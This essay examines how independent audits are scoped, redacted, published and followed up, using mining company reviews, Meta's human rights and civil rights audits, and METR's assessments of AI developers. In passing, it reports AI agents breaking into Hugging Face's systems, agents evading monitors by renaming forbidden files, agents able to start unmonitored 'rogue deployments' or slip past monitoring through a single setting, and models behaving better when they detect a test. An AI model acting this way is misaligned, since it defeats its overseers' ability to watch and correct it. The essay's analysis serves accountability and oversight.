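The assessor must start while the developer can still change the decision the audit concerns. The developer should name that decision in advance, whether it is to release a model, use it internally or relax a safeguard, and wait for the findings before going ahead. If it goes ahead early because of an emergency or a competitor, it should say publicly that the audit was not complete. The assessor should decide how much time the audit needs based on the work involved, and if that time is later cut, the assessor should note this beside the conclusion.

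The assessor must have access to the evidence that would disprove the developer's claim if it were false. Before starting, the assessor can write down what that evidence would be and who holds it. If the claim is that no model works on the company's safety research without supervision, the evidence would include activity logs, computing records and accounts from the people who run the experiments. The same exercise at Microsoft might have led the first reviewers to the storage records for the Netherlands.

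The developer should answer each request by granting it, offering a safer substitute or refusing with a reason. The assessor should publish the refusals in as much detail as security allows. Staff need to be able to speak to the assessor without their managers present, and the assessor should accept information from anyone outside the company, including former employees, customers and journalists. The assessor also needs evidence beyond interviews, because the people interviewed may be those with the most to hide.

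Each finding should include its date, the version of the system, the level of assurance and the changes that would invalidate it. The developer will usually know about such changes first, so it must report them to the assessor promptly and stop citing the finding until the assessor decides whether it is still valid.

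## Reviewing drafts and publishing findings

The company usually reads an assessor's draft before anyone else does. This is useful because outsiders misread internal documents and staff can point out the mistakes. In the summer of 2026, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed to two extra visits to let the investigators address limitations in earlier versions of their report. According to Charnock and colleagues, this extended their time on site from two days to six.

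Company staff who check a draft for errors can also ask for a gentler conclusion, and readers of the published report usually can't tell whether they did.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose an assessor tests a developer's system for monitoring its AI agents and drafts a report. The draft says that the system missed 14 of 40 attempts to copy forbidden files and that the agent avoided detection by renaming the files in a particular way. It recommends that the developer stop relying on the system.

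The developer might show that two of the 14 misses came from a fault in the test, so the correct figure is 12 of 38. It might ask the assessor to leave out the renaming trick until engineers have fixed the weakness, or to change "should stop relying on" to "could further strengthen". It might also decide not to share the report outside the company.

| Change | When it is legitimate | What an outsider needs in order to recognise it |
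|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | When evidence shows that the draft was wrong | The nature of the correction and the reason for it |
| Removing a secret | When publication would help attackers, expose people or give away trade secrets | The reason for each removal, and a statement from someone who has read both versions |
| Softening a conclusion | Only when new evidence or a better argument supports the milder wording | The earlier wording, or a statement from someone who has seen it |
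| Withholding the report | Rarely, and for a limited time, such as while engineers fix a dangerous weakness | Advance notice that the assessment was taking place |

Some requests fit more than one row. Removing figures as secret also softens a finding if readers then learn only that the system "missed some attempts". A company can also present a change of definition as a technical correction, even though it removes half the evidence. An assessor may also soften a draft before the client sees it, as Bainton and Kung's interviewees described, and comparing drafts would not reveal that change.

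Assessors can explain a good deal about the changes they made to a draft in a short note. *Listening to the city*, a study of opinion about the Conga mining project in Peru, includes such a note. The researchers showed their draft to people they had interviewed, and explain that they changed it mainly to correct errors or make it easier to read. Some interviewees thought the draft "too strong" and others "not strong enough". The researchers reported this disagreement but did not change the text in response. Resisting such pressure is easier with interviewees than with a paying client.

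### Newmont's Community Relationships Review

During Newmont's 2007 to 2009 review of its relations with communities, one group of outsiders could publish without any editing by the company, but other outsiders working on the review did not have that protection.

The review began with a shareholder resolution from Christian Brothers Investment Services and ten other faith-based investors. They wanted an independent look at why communities opposed Newmont's mines and how the company was responding. Newmont's board recommended voting for the resolution, and nearly 92% of votes supported it, according to Newmont (2009).

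Kemp and colleagues describe how study teams of researchers and consultants visited individual mines and wrote a report on each. Study directors then used these reports to write a global summary. A panel of eight, which included a community representative, an ethical investor and people from NGOs, advised them. Newmont itself recruited the panel's chair and the study directors, and paid the directors and the study teams. Panellists could choose to work unpaid.

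The study directors and teams had to formally document their independence from Newmont. The panel was also allowed to publish its own unedited report, and it did. According to Earthworks' *New study provides miner with unprecedented opportunity for improving troubled community relations*, the panel criticised the short timetable, the inadequate methods and the company's "institutional defensiveness and resistance". It also thought the review paid too little attention to indigenous peoples, water, gender and community consent.

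In its announcement, Newmont quoted the panel's praise for "a very good report with clear language" and left out these criticisms. This is normal in a press release, and it did little harm here because anyone could read the rest of what the panel had written.

#### Influence on the site reports

The panellists felt strongly that the review had been independent, but some study teams indicated that Newmont's comments on their drafts had influenced the structure, content and tone of the final site reports. Kemp and colleagues cite a Harvard student paper for this, and do not say how many teams said this or which passages changed. Kemp also knew the review first-hand, having studied a closed Newmont mine in Indonesia for it with Evans and other colleagues (*Organisational Learnings from the Minahasa Case Study*, 2008).

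The panellists and the study teams may both have been right, because Newmont could comment on the site reports but could not edit the panel's.

Newmont's comments did not remove all the criticism. The published review found "a consistent lack of accountability" in how the company carried out its community relations objectives, and it found that the company had broken promises to people around the Yanacocha mine in Peru. These findings are serious, but readers cannot tell from them what the earlier drafts contained. A company can also change the effect of a report without removing any finding, for example by having the most serious one moved from the summary to an appendix.

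A panel like Newmont's could check for this if the study teams sent it each report both before and after the company commented. The panel could then use its right to publish to tell readers whether the comments had corrected or weakened the reports.

The people the teams interviewed were in a much weaker position than Newmont. Some stakeholders complained that interviewees waited a year for feedback and that community members could not contact the panel during the review. If a study team had misunderstood a resident's account, that resident would have needed the chance to comment as much as the company did.

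### Meta's India assessment

India was Facebook's largest market by users. Its parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, hired the American law firm Foley Hoag to assess the company's effects on human rights there, including its role in spreading hate speech. Meta says it began this work in 2019. Access Now's *Meta’s Treatment of the India Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2022), an open letter from digital rights groups, puts the start in 2020, after the Wall Street Journal had published articles about bias in the company's India office.

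The most damaging of those articles concerned Ankhi Das, Facebook's most senior executive in India. According to TIME, the Journal reported that Das had stepped in to stop Facebook from removing accounts of members of the ruling Hindu nationalist party, some of whom had called for violence against Muslims. Das resigned in October 2020. Many people therefore expected the assessment to examine whether Facebook was applying its rules more leniently to the ruling party.

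Foley Hoag interviewed more than 40 activists, journalists and other members of civil society. Rights groups gave it hundreds of examples of inflammatory posts and suggested ways to police the platform better.

#### The reported narrowing

By late 2021, the law firm had not finished its report. *Facebook Is Stifling Independent Report on Its Impact in India* (2021), a Wall Street Journal story, reported complaints from rights groups that Facebook's human rights team had narrowed the draft's scope and was delaying the work. Ratik Asokan of India Civil Watch International, which had given the firm information, said Facebook was "trying to kill it". He said the company had raised technical objections through the firm, such as changing the definition of hate speech that the report could include.

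More than 20 organisations then asked Meta to publish the complete assessment, in a letter that appears in APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022). The letter shows that many groups shared the concern, but it relies on the Journal's reporting, so it adds little evidence that the narrowing took place. Foley Hoag and Meta explained the delay differently. In Onmanorama's *Facebook critics call for release of India human rights review* (2022), Gare Smith of Foley Hoag said such projects are complex in a country as large and diverse as India. Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights policy, said the company wanted the work to be thorough.

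Facebook would have been right to object to the definition of hate speech if the draft had counted ordinary criticism of a religion. But if the new definition excluded the kinds of posts that Facebook had failed to remove, the objection would have taken the main problem out of the report. An outsider can't judge which without seeing both definitions and the posts that the change affected, and nobody has published them.

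#### Four pages

In July 2022, about two years after the Journal's articles, Meta published an 83-page report on human rights across its business. The report included Meta's own four-page summary of the India assessment. Meta listed the areas in which Foley Hoag had made recommendations, such as content moderation and oversight, but not the recommendations themselves. It then described in seven paragraphs what it was already doing in India. In a disclaimer, Meta said that publishing the summary did not mean it accepted any of the findings or the methods behind them.

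Ritumbra Manuvie, a legal scholar whom Foley Hoag had interviewed, called Meta's summary a cover-up. Manuvie told TIME that interviewees had clearly described how Facebook helped groups hunt down interfaith couples and publish their personal details. The summary did not mention this. But Manuvie could not know whether Foley Hoag had rejected the evidence, included it in the full report or dropped it after Meta objected.

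It is similarly unclear why the assessment did not address the allegation of bias. According to Meta's summary, civil society groups had raised it, but the assessors neither assessed it nor reached a conclusion. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* points out that Meta has not explained why. Meta may have left the subject out of the original terms, Foley Hoag may have been unable to get the evidence, or the subject may have been in an early draft and was dropped when the scope narrowed. Only the last of these would be interference with a draft. Publishing the original terms and a dated list of changes to them would show which explanation is right without exposing anyone Foley Hoag interviewed.

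#### The security argument

Meta officials cited security as the reason for publishing so little. *Meta Officials Cite Security Concerns* (2022), another Wall Street Journal story, drew on recordings of private briefings for rights groups. Iain Levine, a senior human rights adviser at Meta, said in the briefings that the human rights team had wanted to publish more, but that people "at the highest levels of the company" had decided against it, on internal and external advice. By his account, the team was overruled on publication, though it could still have narrowed the assessment, as rights groups had alleged.

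Meta (2022) told critics that it had consulted several human rights and legal experts. It cited Principle 21(c) of the UN Guiding Principles, under which a company's disclosures should not endanger affected people or staff. The danger was plausible. Even the groups behind Access Now's letter, who wanted the full report, acknowledged that such assessments could reveal behaviour that would expose Meta's staff to government targeting or legal liability. A detailed account could also have helped someone identify the people who had spoken to Foley Hoag.

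Critics replied that Meta could have removed the dangerous details and published the rest. In its statement *Meta*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 cited another part of the same principle, which requires companies to provide enough information for outsiders to judge whether their response is adequate. The group also wanted future assessors to write their reports with security in mind, so that companies could publish them in full. The letter's signatories asked Meta to explain the security problem to Indian civil society in more detail and to let contributors read all the findings, including those it could not make public.

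Access Now's *Meta must disclose India's Human Rights Impact Assessment* contrasts the four pages on India with the 62-page Myanmar report that Meta released in 2018 and a report of more than 100 pages on encryption. The comparison shows that Meta could publish long assessments when it chose to, but not that doing so for India would have been equally safe.

The critics have the stronger argument. Security is a good reason to remove names, quotations and perhaps whole passages about officials, but a poor reason to withhold every recommendation. Advice to hire more moderators who speak a particular language, for example, seems unlikely to endanger anyone. Security also doesn't explain why the assessors reached no conclusion about bias, because Meta cited it as a reason to publish less, not to study less.

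Meta also said that no other technology company had at that time published anything from an assessment of a particular country. If the company that publishes four pages is criticized more than those that publish nothing, other companies may conclude that it is safer not to publish. This is a reason to agree on the form of publication before the work begins, when neither side knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

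Meta told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish anything more on the assessment. A later shareholder resolution called for a new assessment of bias, partly because investors could not read the full recommendations. The resolution, recorded in PRI's *Assessing Allegations of Biased Operations in India at Meta*, received 4.61% of the vote.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In its 2026 assessment of four AI developers, METR had much more control over publication than Foley Hoag appears to have had. METR also described how its relationship with the developers affected its report, which makes the report a good source on such effects.

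The question was whether AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process, which went roughly as follows:

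1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report about all four companies.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft. This was a notice rather than a request for approval, though METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

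METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The published report also contained details a developer might have preferred to keep private. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR found that changing a single setting could make some of Anthropic's agent activity bypass the company's monitoring entirely.

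However, a company can gain some influence over conclusions by controlling which evidence is published. Suppose METR had three good examples of a weakness and the company would let it publish only one. METR could still state its conclusion, but readers would find it less convincing. A cautious assessor might then soften its wording to what the remaining example could support, without being asked.

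#### Redaction statements

To deal with this problem, METR placed a redaction statement at the top of the report, assuring readers that, except where noted otherwise, the companies had not removed any information important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement helps because it comes from someone who has seen the missing material. Foley Hoag made no comparable public statement about Meta's summary.

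The statement's usefulness depends on the threshold for mentioning a redaction. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Companies also removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mention these individually.

METR has used other forms of disclosure. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed the redactions in a reply on the forum LessWrong. They covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none had affected METR's conclusions or tone. A list like this reveals very little but lets readers consider whether the missing items might matter.

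A statement about redactions can also be accurate and still omit a lot. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked it to comment. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and METR plainly stated that it had not reviewed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A less careful assessor could have written "no redactions" and let readers assume that they had seen everything.

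#### What METR held back

METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

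METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in this account shows that they are wrong. Cutting a weak and irrelevant claim is good editing, but METR gave its relationships with the companies as part of the reason, so readers may wonder whether it would have held a flattering claim to the same standard. METR takes no money from AI companies, so this pressure came from its need for access.

The lack of comparisons also means that customers and regulators have no ranking to show which of the four companies monitors its agents worst, and that a company with weak monitoring is under less pressure to catch up. METR may have had to accept this to get four competitors into one study.

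METR deserves credit for publishing all of this, but it did so in a footnote to the executive summary. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short update for its supporters, calls the work the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date and does not mention these limits. That description may well be right, but someone deciding how far to rely on the findings also needs the footnote.

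#### Silent exit

According to the same footnote, each company could leave the pilot without any announcement until it approved its non-public information for the report. The four listed participants could therefore be all the companies that started or only those that stayed.

Suppose ten companies join an assessment and three of them have serious failings. After reading their private reports, two of the three leave. The public report covers the remaining eight companies, one of which has serious failings. Even if every sentence in the report is accurate, readers see a rate of one in eight, or 12.5%, when the true rate was three in ten, or 30%.

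More generally, if n companies join, k of them have serious failings and x of those k leave unseen, the published rate is

(k − x) / (n − x)

which is lower than the true rate, k/n, whenever x is above zero and at least one sound company has joined. The bias can also go the other way. If two sound companies left to protect trade secrets, readers would see three failures in eight, or 37.5%. But a company that has just read a bad private report has the stronger reason to leave.

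Just knowing that ten companies had joined and eight had finished would help readers a great deal. If the assessments of those eight were right, readers could work out that between one and three of the ten had serious failings. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might also be able to work out which companies had left, which is presumably why a company would want the numbers kept private.

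A company can benefit from this option without using it. An assessor who knows that a participant could withdraw from the study has a reason to agree to a redaction it requests, especially if losing that participant would make the study much less valuable.

Silent exit was defensible in a pilot. The process had no established template, and some companies might have refused to join if leaving would have caused a scandal. The public probably learned more from a study of four companies under these terms than it would have from a stricter one that no company joined. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Silent exit is harder to defend once companies know what to expect and start citing the results as assurance.

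A ban on silent exit would still let developers choose whether to be assessed in the first place. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who decide this case by case may be more willing to hold an assessment when they expect good results. A company with serious failings might then never join, so it would have no departure to announce. A regular schedule would help more, because a missed round would be visible.

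### Arguments for confidentiality

Publishing everything could make assessments less honest, because an engineer might speak more openly, and an assessor might write more bluntly, if the details will stay private. Brundage and colleagues point out that public reports of safety problems can lead to a media backlash, which gives developers a reason to hide information and assessors a reason to soften what they write. Charnock and colleagues add that once a company has shared board minutes or incident reports with an evaluator, a court may be able to force their disclosure.

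One answer is to write different versions for different readers. METR did this with its private reports, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a fuller arrangement. The company and a body that oversees evaluators would get the complete findings. Dispute panels would see the parts relevant to their case, and businesses that use the AI system would get the findings about their own use. Standards bodies and policymakers would receive anonymous information about trends across many assessments. The public would get a structured statement of what the assessor examined, the overall result and the limitations.

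This would protect secrets, but the public statement could be nearly as uninformative as Meta's four pages. A short statement is more trustworthy if the assessor writes it and someone outside the company has read the full version. A voluntary audit may have no overseeing body to read the full version, so the developer and the assessor would have to agree in advance on a person or panel to do it.

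Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing detailed reports, not just summaries, at least every quarter. These would include the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether any removal was material to the conclusions. Detailed public reporting seems the better default for risks that could affect people who never deal with the company.

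### The condition on drafts, redactions and publication

The assessor, not the developer, must decide what the report concludes and when it appears. Readers must be able to find out what kinds of changes the developer asked for, what it removed and whether any participant left.

Before the work starts, the assessor should announce the audit, its question, the planned publication date and the rules on who may see, change or release the report. The groups behind Access Now's letter asked Meta for such rules in its future reviews. An early announcement makes a report hard to suppress, because people will ask what happened to it. If the developer ends the audit early, the assessor should be free to say so and to say what stage the audit had reached, even if it cannot reveal its findings.

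The developer should comment on the draft in writing, label each comment as a correction, a security request or a disagreement, and support corrections with evidence. If a disagreement persuades the assessor to change the report, the assessor should explain the change. Otherwise, the disagreement belongs in the developer's published response. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes about technical findings to other qualified evaluators and keeping unresolved ones visible in the record. People whose evidence or conduct the report describes should also be able to check the relevant passages, as the family in the Tragadero Grande dispute could.

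Both sides should agree in advance on a short list of grounds for redaction, such as details that would help an attacker, trade secrets and personal information, but not embarrassment. The assessor should mark where each redaction falls and give its ground, or at least list the kinds of material removed, as Sato did. The assessor should also consider whether someone who read only the public version would think better of the developer's safety than someone who had read both versions and, if so, say this beside the conclusion. This test is easier to apply than asking whether a redaction was "important".

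A second reader should compare the draft that the developer first received with the final report, and publish a short, unedited opinion on whether the changes weakened the report. This could be one person with the right expertise and no business ties to the developer. The report's readers have to rely on the assessor to disclose anything it left out before the developer saw the draft, and why, as METR did.

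The developer may need publication delayed while it fixes a weakness that attackers could exploit. The delay should have a fixed end date, and the assessor should publish the rest of the report on time if it can do so safely. A developer that wants the right to approve the whole report can still commission private advice, and may learn a lot from it, but it should not publicly cite that advice as an independent audit.

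## Acting on the findings

Publishing a report on a company's problems doesn't guarantee that the company will fix them. The company decides which recommendations to accept, who will carry them out and when to call the work finished. It usually writes the progress reports too, so even when the assessor is honest, the company may be the only judge of whether it followed the advice.

The mining companies' progress reports that Kemp and colleagues examined tended to count activities instead of outcomes, and moved away from some of the issues people had raised. The focus on activities is understandable, because a company controls them and can count them easily. It can train all its guards in a month, but villagers may take years to stop fearing them.

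### The elements of a checkable response

Suppose an assessor finds that a developer's monitoring system missed 12 of 38 attempts by AI agents to copy forbidden files, and that one of those agents then posted customers' data online. The developer could respond in either of these ways:

| Element | A response that is hard to check | A response that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to each recommendation | "We welcome the report" | The developer accepts, partly accepts or declines it, and gives a reason |
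| Owner | "Our teams are working on this" | The head of security, who reports to the board |
| Deadline | "In the coming months" | 31 March, with a public explanation of any delay |
| Measure of outcome | The number of engineers on the project | The share of new attempts that the system misses |
| Outside recheck | The developer announces that it has fixed the problem | The assessor repeats the test |
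| Remedy | A general apology | The developer tells the customers, gets the data taken down and compensates them for losses |

The recheck needs new attempts, because engineers could block the 12 that got through and leave the underlying weakness in place. It also needs enough of them. If the system caught all 38 of a fresh set of independent attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7.6%, because a system with that rate would catch 38 in a row about one time in twenty:

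(1 − 0.076)³⁸ ≈ 0.05

With 300 attempts and no misses, the same calculation gives about 1%.

The developer doesn't have to accept every recommendation. Assessors make mistakes, and some of their ideas cost more than they are worth. Refusing a recommendation and explaining why is more useful to readers than vaguely accepting it, because other experts can judge the reason.

### Cerrejón and the village of Tabaco

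Cerrejón is a huge open-pit coal mine in La Guajira, one of the poorest regions of Colombia. Anglo American, BHP Billiton and Xstrata owned it in 2007. The most bitter dispute over the mine was about Tabaco, a village on land the mine's earlier operators had wanted for an expansion. The independent review panel's *Cerrejon Coal and Social Responsibility* (2008) reports that the villagers' opponents and supporters disagreed about much of what had happened, but it dates the alleged destruction of the village to between August 2001 and April 2002. Some former residents later worked with the company on new livelihoods. Others formed a relocation committee and held out for compensation and a new village.

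Critics complained to Australia's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The Australian office led the case, which also involved companies in Britain and Switzerland. OECD (2009) records that the companies said Cerrejón had already set up an independent review, and that all parties agreed to suspend the complaint until the review was over. Kemp and colleagues instead describe the review as part of the negotiated response to the complaint. Either way, Cerrejón had good reason to take the results seriously, because the complaint was only suspended.

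Cerrejón chose and paid the four panellists. The chair was John Harker, a Canadian university president who later led the Amulsar panel in Armenia. Another member worked for International Alert, a peace-building NGO that Cerrejón named in 2008 as a partner in one of its human rights projects. Panellists have since suggested that Cerrejón chose them because they had dealt with the company before. The panel hired a consultancy, Social Capital Group, to do the fieldwork, and Cerrejón paid the consultancy directly too.

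#### What the panel recommended

Critics had accused Cerrejón of "strangulation", making life so difficult for villagers that they would leave without compensation. The panel found that senior managers had no such policy, but that some communities had struggled to keep up their old activities since the mine arrived. It thought the indigenous Wayuu had probably benefited least from the mine, although they were the most affected.

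On Tabaco, the panel looked for a settlement "without apportioning blame". It recommended that Cerrejón pay the compensation it held in escrow, adjusted for inflation and with interest, and offer other families money for development projects. It also proposed communal land with a community centre and a church. Avoiding blame may have made a settlement easier, but it left the former residents without a finding on whether anyone had wronged them.

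#### What Cerrejón promised

Two months later, Cerrejón (2008) published a response with 24 action items. Its promises on Tabaco were fairly precise. It would propose an independent facilitator to the former residents, try to settle the outstanding issues by the end of 2008, and report publicly every six months until they were settled. The facilitator would have to agree to each report. The company also accepted that it should offer resettlement to communities the mine harmed indirectly, not only those whose land it needed.

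Other parts of the response were harder to check. Cerrejón said it would "redouble" its efforts to engage with stakeholders but did not say how anyone would know whether it had. It also reported that 6,553 people had received its human rights training. The panel had heard allegations that guards and public forces harassed local people, and nobody could tell from that number whether any such harassment had stopped. The panel had asked for indicators of the training's success, and the company promised to develop them by the end of 2008.

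#### What happened next

Cerrejón and former residents reached an accord on Tabaco. Pérez Araújo, the lawyer in the Tabaco case, named Harker as the mediator. Harker's knowledge of the dispute probably helped, but someone who has mediated a settlement can't easily judge it as an outsider.

In its *First Progress Report on Cerrejon's Social Engagement Commitments*, from October 2008, Cerrejón said it would focus on rebuilding Tabaco, gaining the trust of local communities and adopting international standards. The report included a table of actions and timetables. The following spring, Cerrejón (2009) described a set of "11 Commandments" for a new corporate culture, with trust and dialogue among the priorities, though a company can write such a list without knowing whether anyone trusts it more.

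By the time of its *Ninth Report on the Progress of Cerrejon's Social Commitment*, Cerrejón had completed 20 of its 24 projects, or 83%. That report came about four years after the first, if the company kept to its six-monthly schedule. But the unfinished projects included five resettlements and the symbolic site for Tabaco, and the panel had called resettlement the "central" issue. The company explained that the most complex projects depended on several institutions and on long engagement with communities. That is a fair reason for delay, but a completion rate can mislead because the easiest items tend to be finished first. The same caution applies to Marlin, where civil society groups counted 24 of 42 recommendations as completed.

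Cerrejón paid for an outside check, Social Capital Group's *External technical review report* (2010). The consultancy knew the area and the recommendations because it had done the panel's fieldwork. But it prepared the review for the company's department of sustainability and public affairs, and could hope for more work there.

The review led to real changes in policy, but the community members who doubted its independence also questioned its transparency, with some reason. Cerrejón apparently never published its criteria for choosing the panel, and nobody published the consultants' fieldwork report. It is also unclear how much the company discussed the panel's report with the communities.

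In its 2008 response, Cerrejón wrote that its presence should measurably improve the quality of life in nearby communities, which is a better test than a list of completed projects. To apply it, the company could have asked someone the families trusted to record their income, housing and access to water before they moved and again several years later. Ideally, the families would also have had a say in when a resettlement counted as complete.

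### Meta's civil rights audit

Cerrejón mainly struggled to finish what it had promised. Meta's civil rights audit raises the question of what happens when a company later changes its mind.

In 2018, Facebook began an audit of its effects on civil rights in the United States, under pressure from civil rights groups and members of Congress. Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, led the work with lawyers from Relman Colfax. The auditors published two updates before their final report in July 2020, which let them publicly follow up on unresolved issues.

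Facebook made several changes during the audit. It tightened its rules on white nationalism and on false information about voting. After a legal settlement in 2019, it also stopped advertisers from using age, gender or ZIP code to target adverts for housing, jobs and credit. The final report was still severe. The auditors objected in particular to Facebook's decision to leave up President Trump's posts about postal voting, and thought that such decisions endangered progress elsewhere.

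Meta created a senior civil rights post, and in November 2021 it reported on 117 recommendations and commitments. It counted 65 as implemented and 42 as in progress or ongoing, was still considering eight, and had declined two. This was a good response because it accounted for every item and admitted some refusals, although Meta itself decided what counted as implemented.

In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, removed several prohibitions from its hate speech rules and stopped searching automatically for less serious violations. It argued that it had been suppressing too much legitimate speech, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. A few days later, it ended its main diversity programmes.

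The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, said in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, without publishing any prior assessment of their effects on human rights. It asked Meta to assess the risks to vulnerable groups and to report on its progress every six months. In decisions published at the same time, the Board agreed that Meta should leave up two videos about transgender people, so its criticism of the process didn't depend on opposing every looser rule.

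The audit still had some value despite these changes, because people benefited from the stricter rules while they lasted. Companies should also be able to drop a rule that an auditor once liked, since rules can have unexpected bad effects and a company that could never withdraw a promise would make fewer of them. But an audit's list of completed recommendations normally doesn't include reversals, so someone reading the 2021 figures in 2026 could think that Meta was still doing everything it had counted as implemented.

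How easily a company can withdraw a commitment also depends on where the commitment comes from. Meta could change its hate speech rules on its own, but if it had changed the advertising restrictions while the settlement bound it, the other parties could have gone to court.

### OpenAI's response to advice on gpt-oss

OpenAI and METR both published accounts of what OpenAI did with outside advice on gpt-oss, models that anyone can download and modify, so readers can compare the two accounts.

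METR (2025) made 17 recommendations on OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain the larger model to be dangerous, and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI had asked for ideas that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR later checked what OpenAI had done about the six:

| METR's request | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Fixed flaws that had inflated scores and reran the models | Implemented |
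| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures containing deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Show how scores change with more computing effort at test time | Published this for one evaluation, by METR's count | Implemented |
| State the resources that a weaker attacker would have | Defined the attacker in its paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
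| Publish clear criteria for a "High" level of capability | Described a "holistic process" and explained why it used ProtocolQA | Partly addressed |

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It gave reasons for declining the other three urgent ones. One was to let the model attempt every test several times and keep the best answer, which OpenAI thought would add little to experiments it had already run. Another was to compare open and closed models after adjusting for refusals, and OpenAI also expected to learn little from this.

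The remaining proposal was to stop using ProtocolQA in decisions about danger levels, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying the test measured something its other tests missed. The refusal seems reasonable, especially as METR had asked for more work on ProtocolQA. A developer with several reviewers may be unable to follow all their advice, which is a good reason not to judge the developer by the percentage it adopts.

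OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's own tally was eight. The difference probably comes from the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR considered only partly addressed.

That one item matters even though the difference is small. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the rule for combining the tests could decide whether OpenAI classed a model as highly capable. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

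Confidentiality also limited what METR could say about OpenAI's response. METR's discussion of the criteria originally described differences between OpenAI's draft paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this description because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some of the evidence on how OpenAI had reacted to the advice.

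### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly, so readers can follow some of its objections over a year. In the first report it reviewed, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions on their own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After both sides revised their documents, three significant and nine minor issues remained.

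One exchange uncovered a factual error. METR asked for details about Anthropic's claim that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, where people might otherwise see them. Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended reading the review of the original, so readers could see which problems Anthropic had dealt with only after METR pointed them out.

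#### Objections that came back

The number of objections can fall without the risk falling. METR complained in several places that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning, which Anthropic could fix by rewriting those passages. Two of METR's larger concerns from October 2025 remained in March.

One concern was that a model might recognise a test and behave better during it. METR had recommended measuring how well models can tell tests from real use. In March, its main disagreement with Anthropic was over this problem, and it again recommended investigating it.

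The other concern was how Anthropic could show that a model was not capable enough to be dangerous. In October, METR had advised it to develop tests that could establish an upper limit on future models' abilities. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

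Staff survey results were also a problem in Anthropic's wider risk report of February 2026. METR (2026) found the report's section on automated research inadequately supported and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed the risk was very low, partly because its own tests suggested the model could not do the research in key fields. In its updated review, METR found the argument inadequate even with Anthropic's planned changes. Anthropic wrote both reports before METR's spring reviews came out, so it could not have ignored their advice, but METR had asked for better tests the previous October.

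#### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its best task-based tests of automated research had also become too easy to measure the limits of the models' abilities, a problem METR had wanted it to prepare for.

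Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could still veto publication but asked for no redactions. METR had said in March that it wanted to replace such vetoes with a right to redact. METR's two November publications describe only a right to redact, which suggests that it secured this change.

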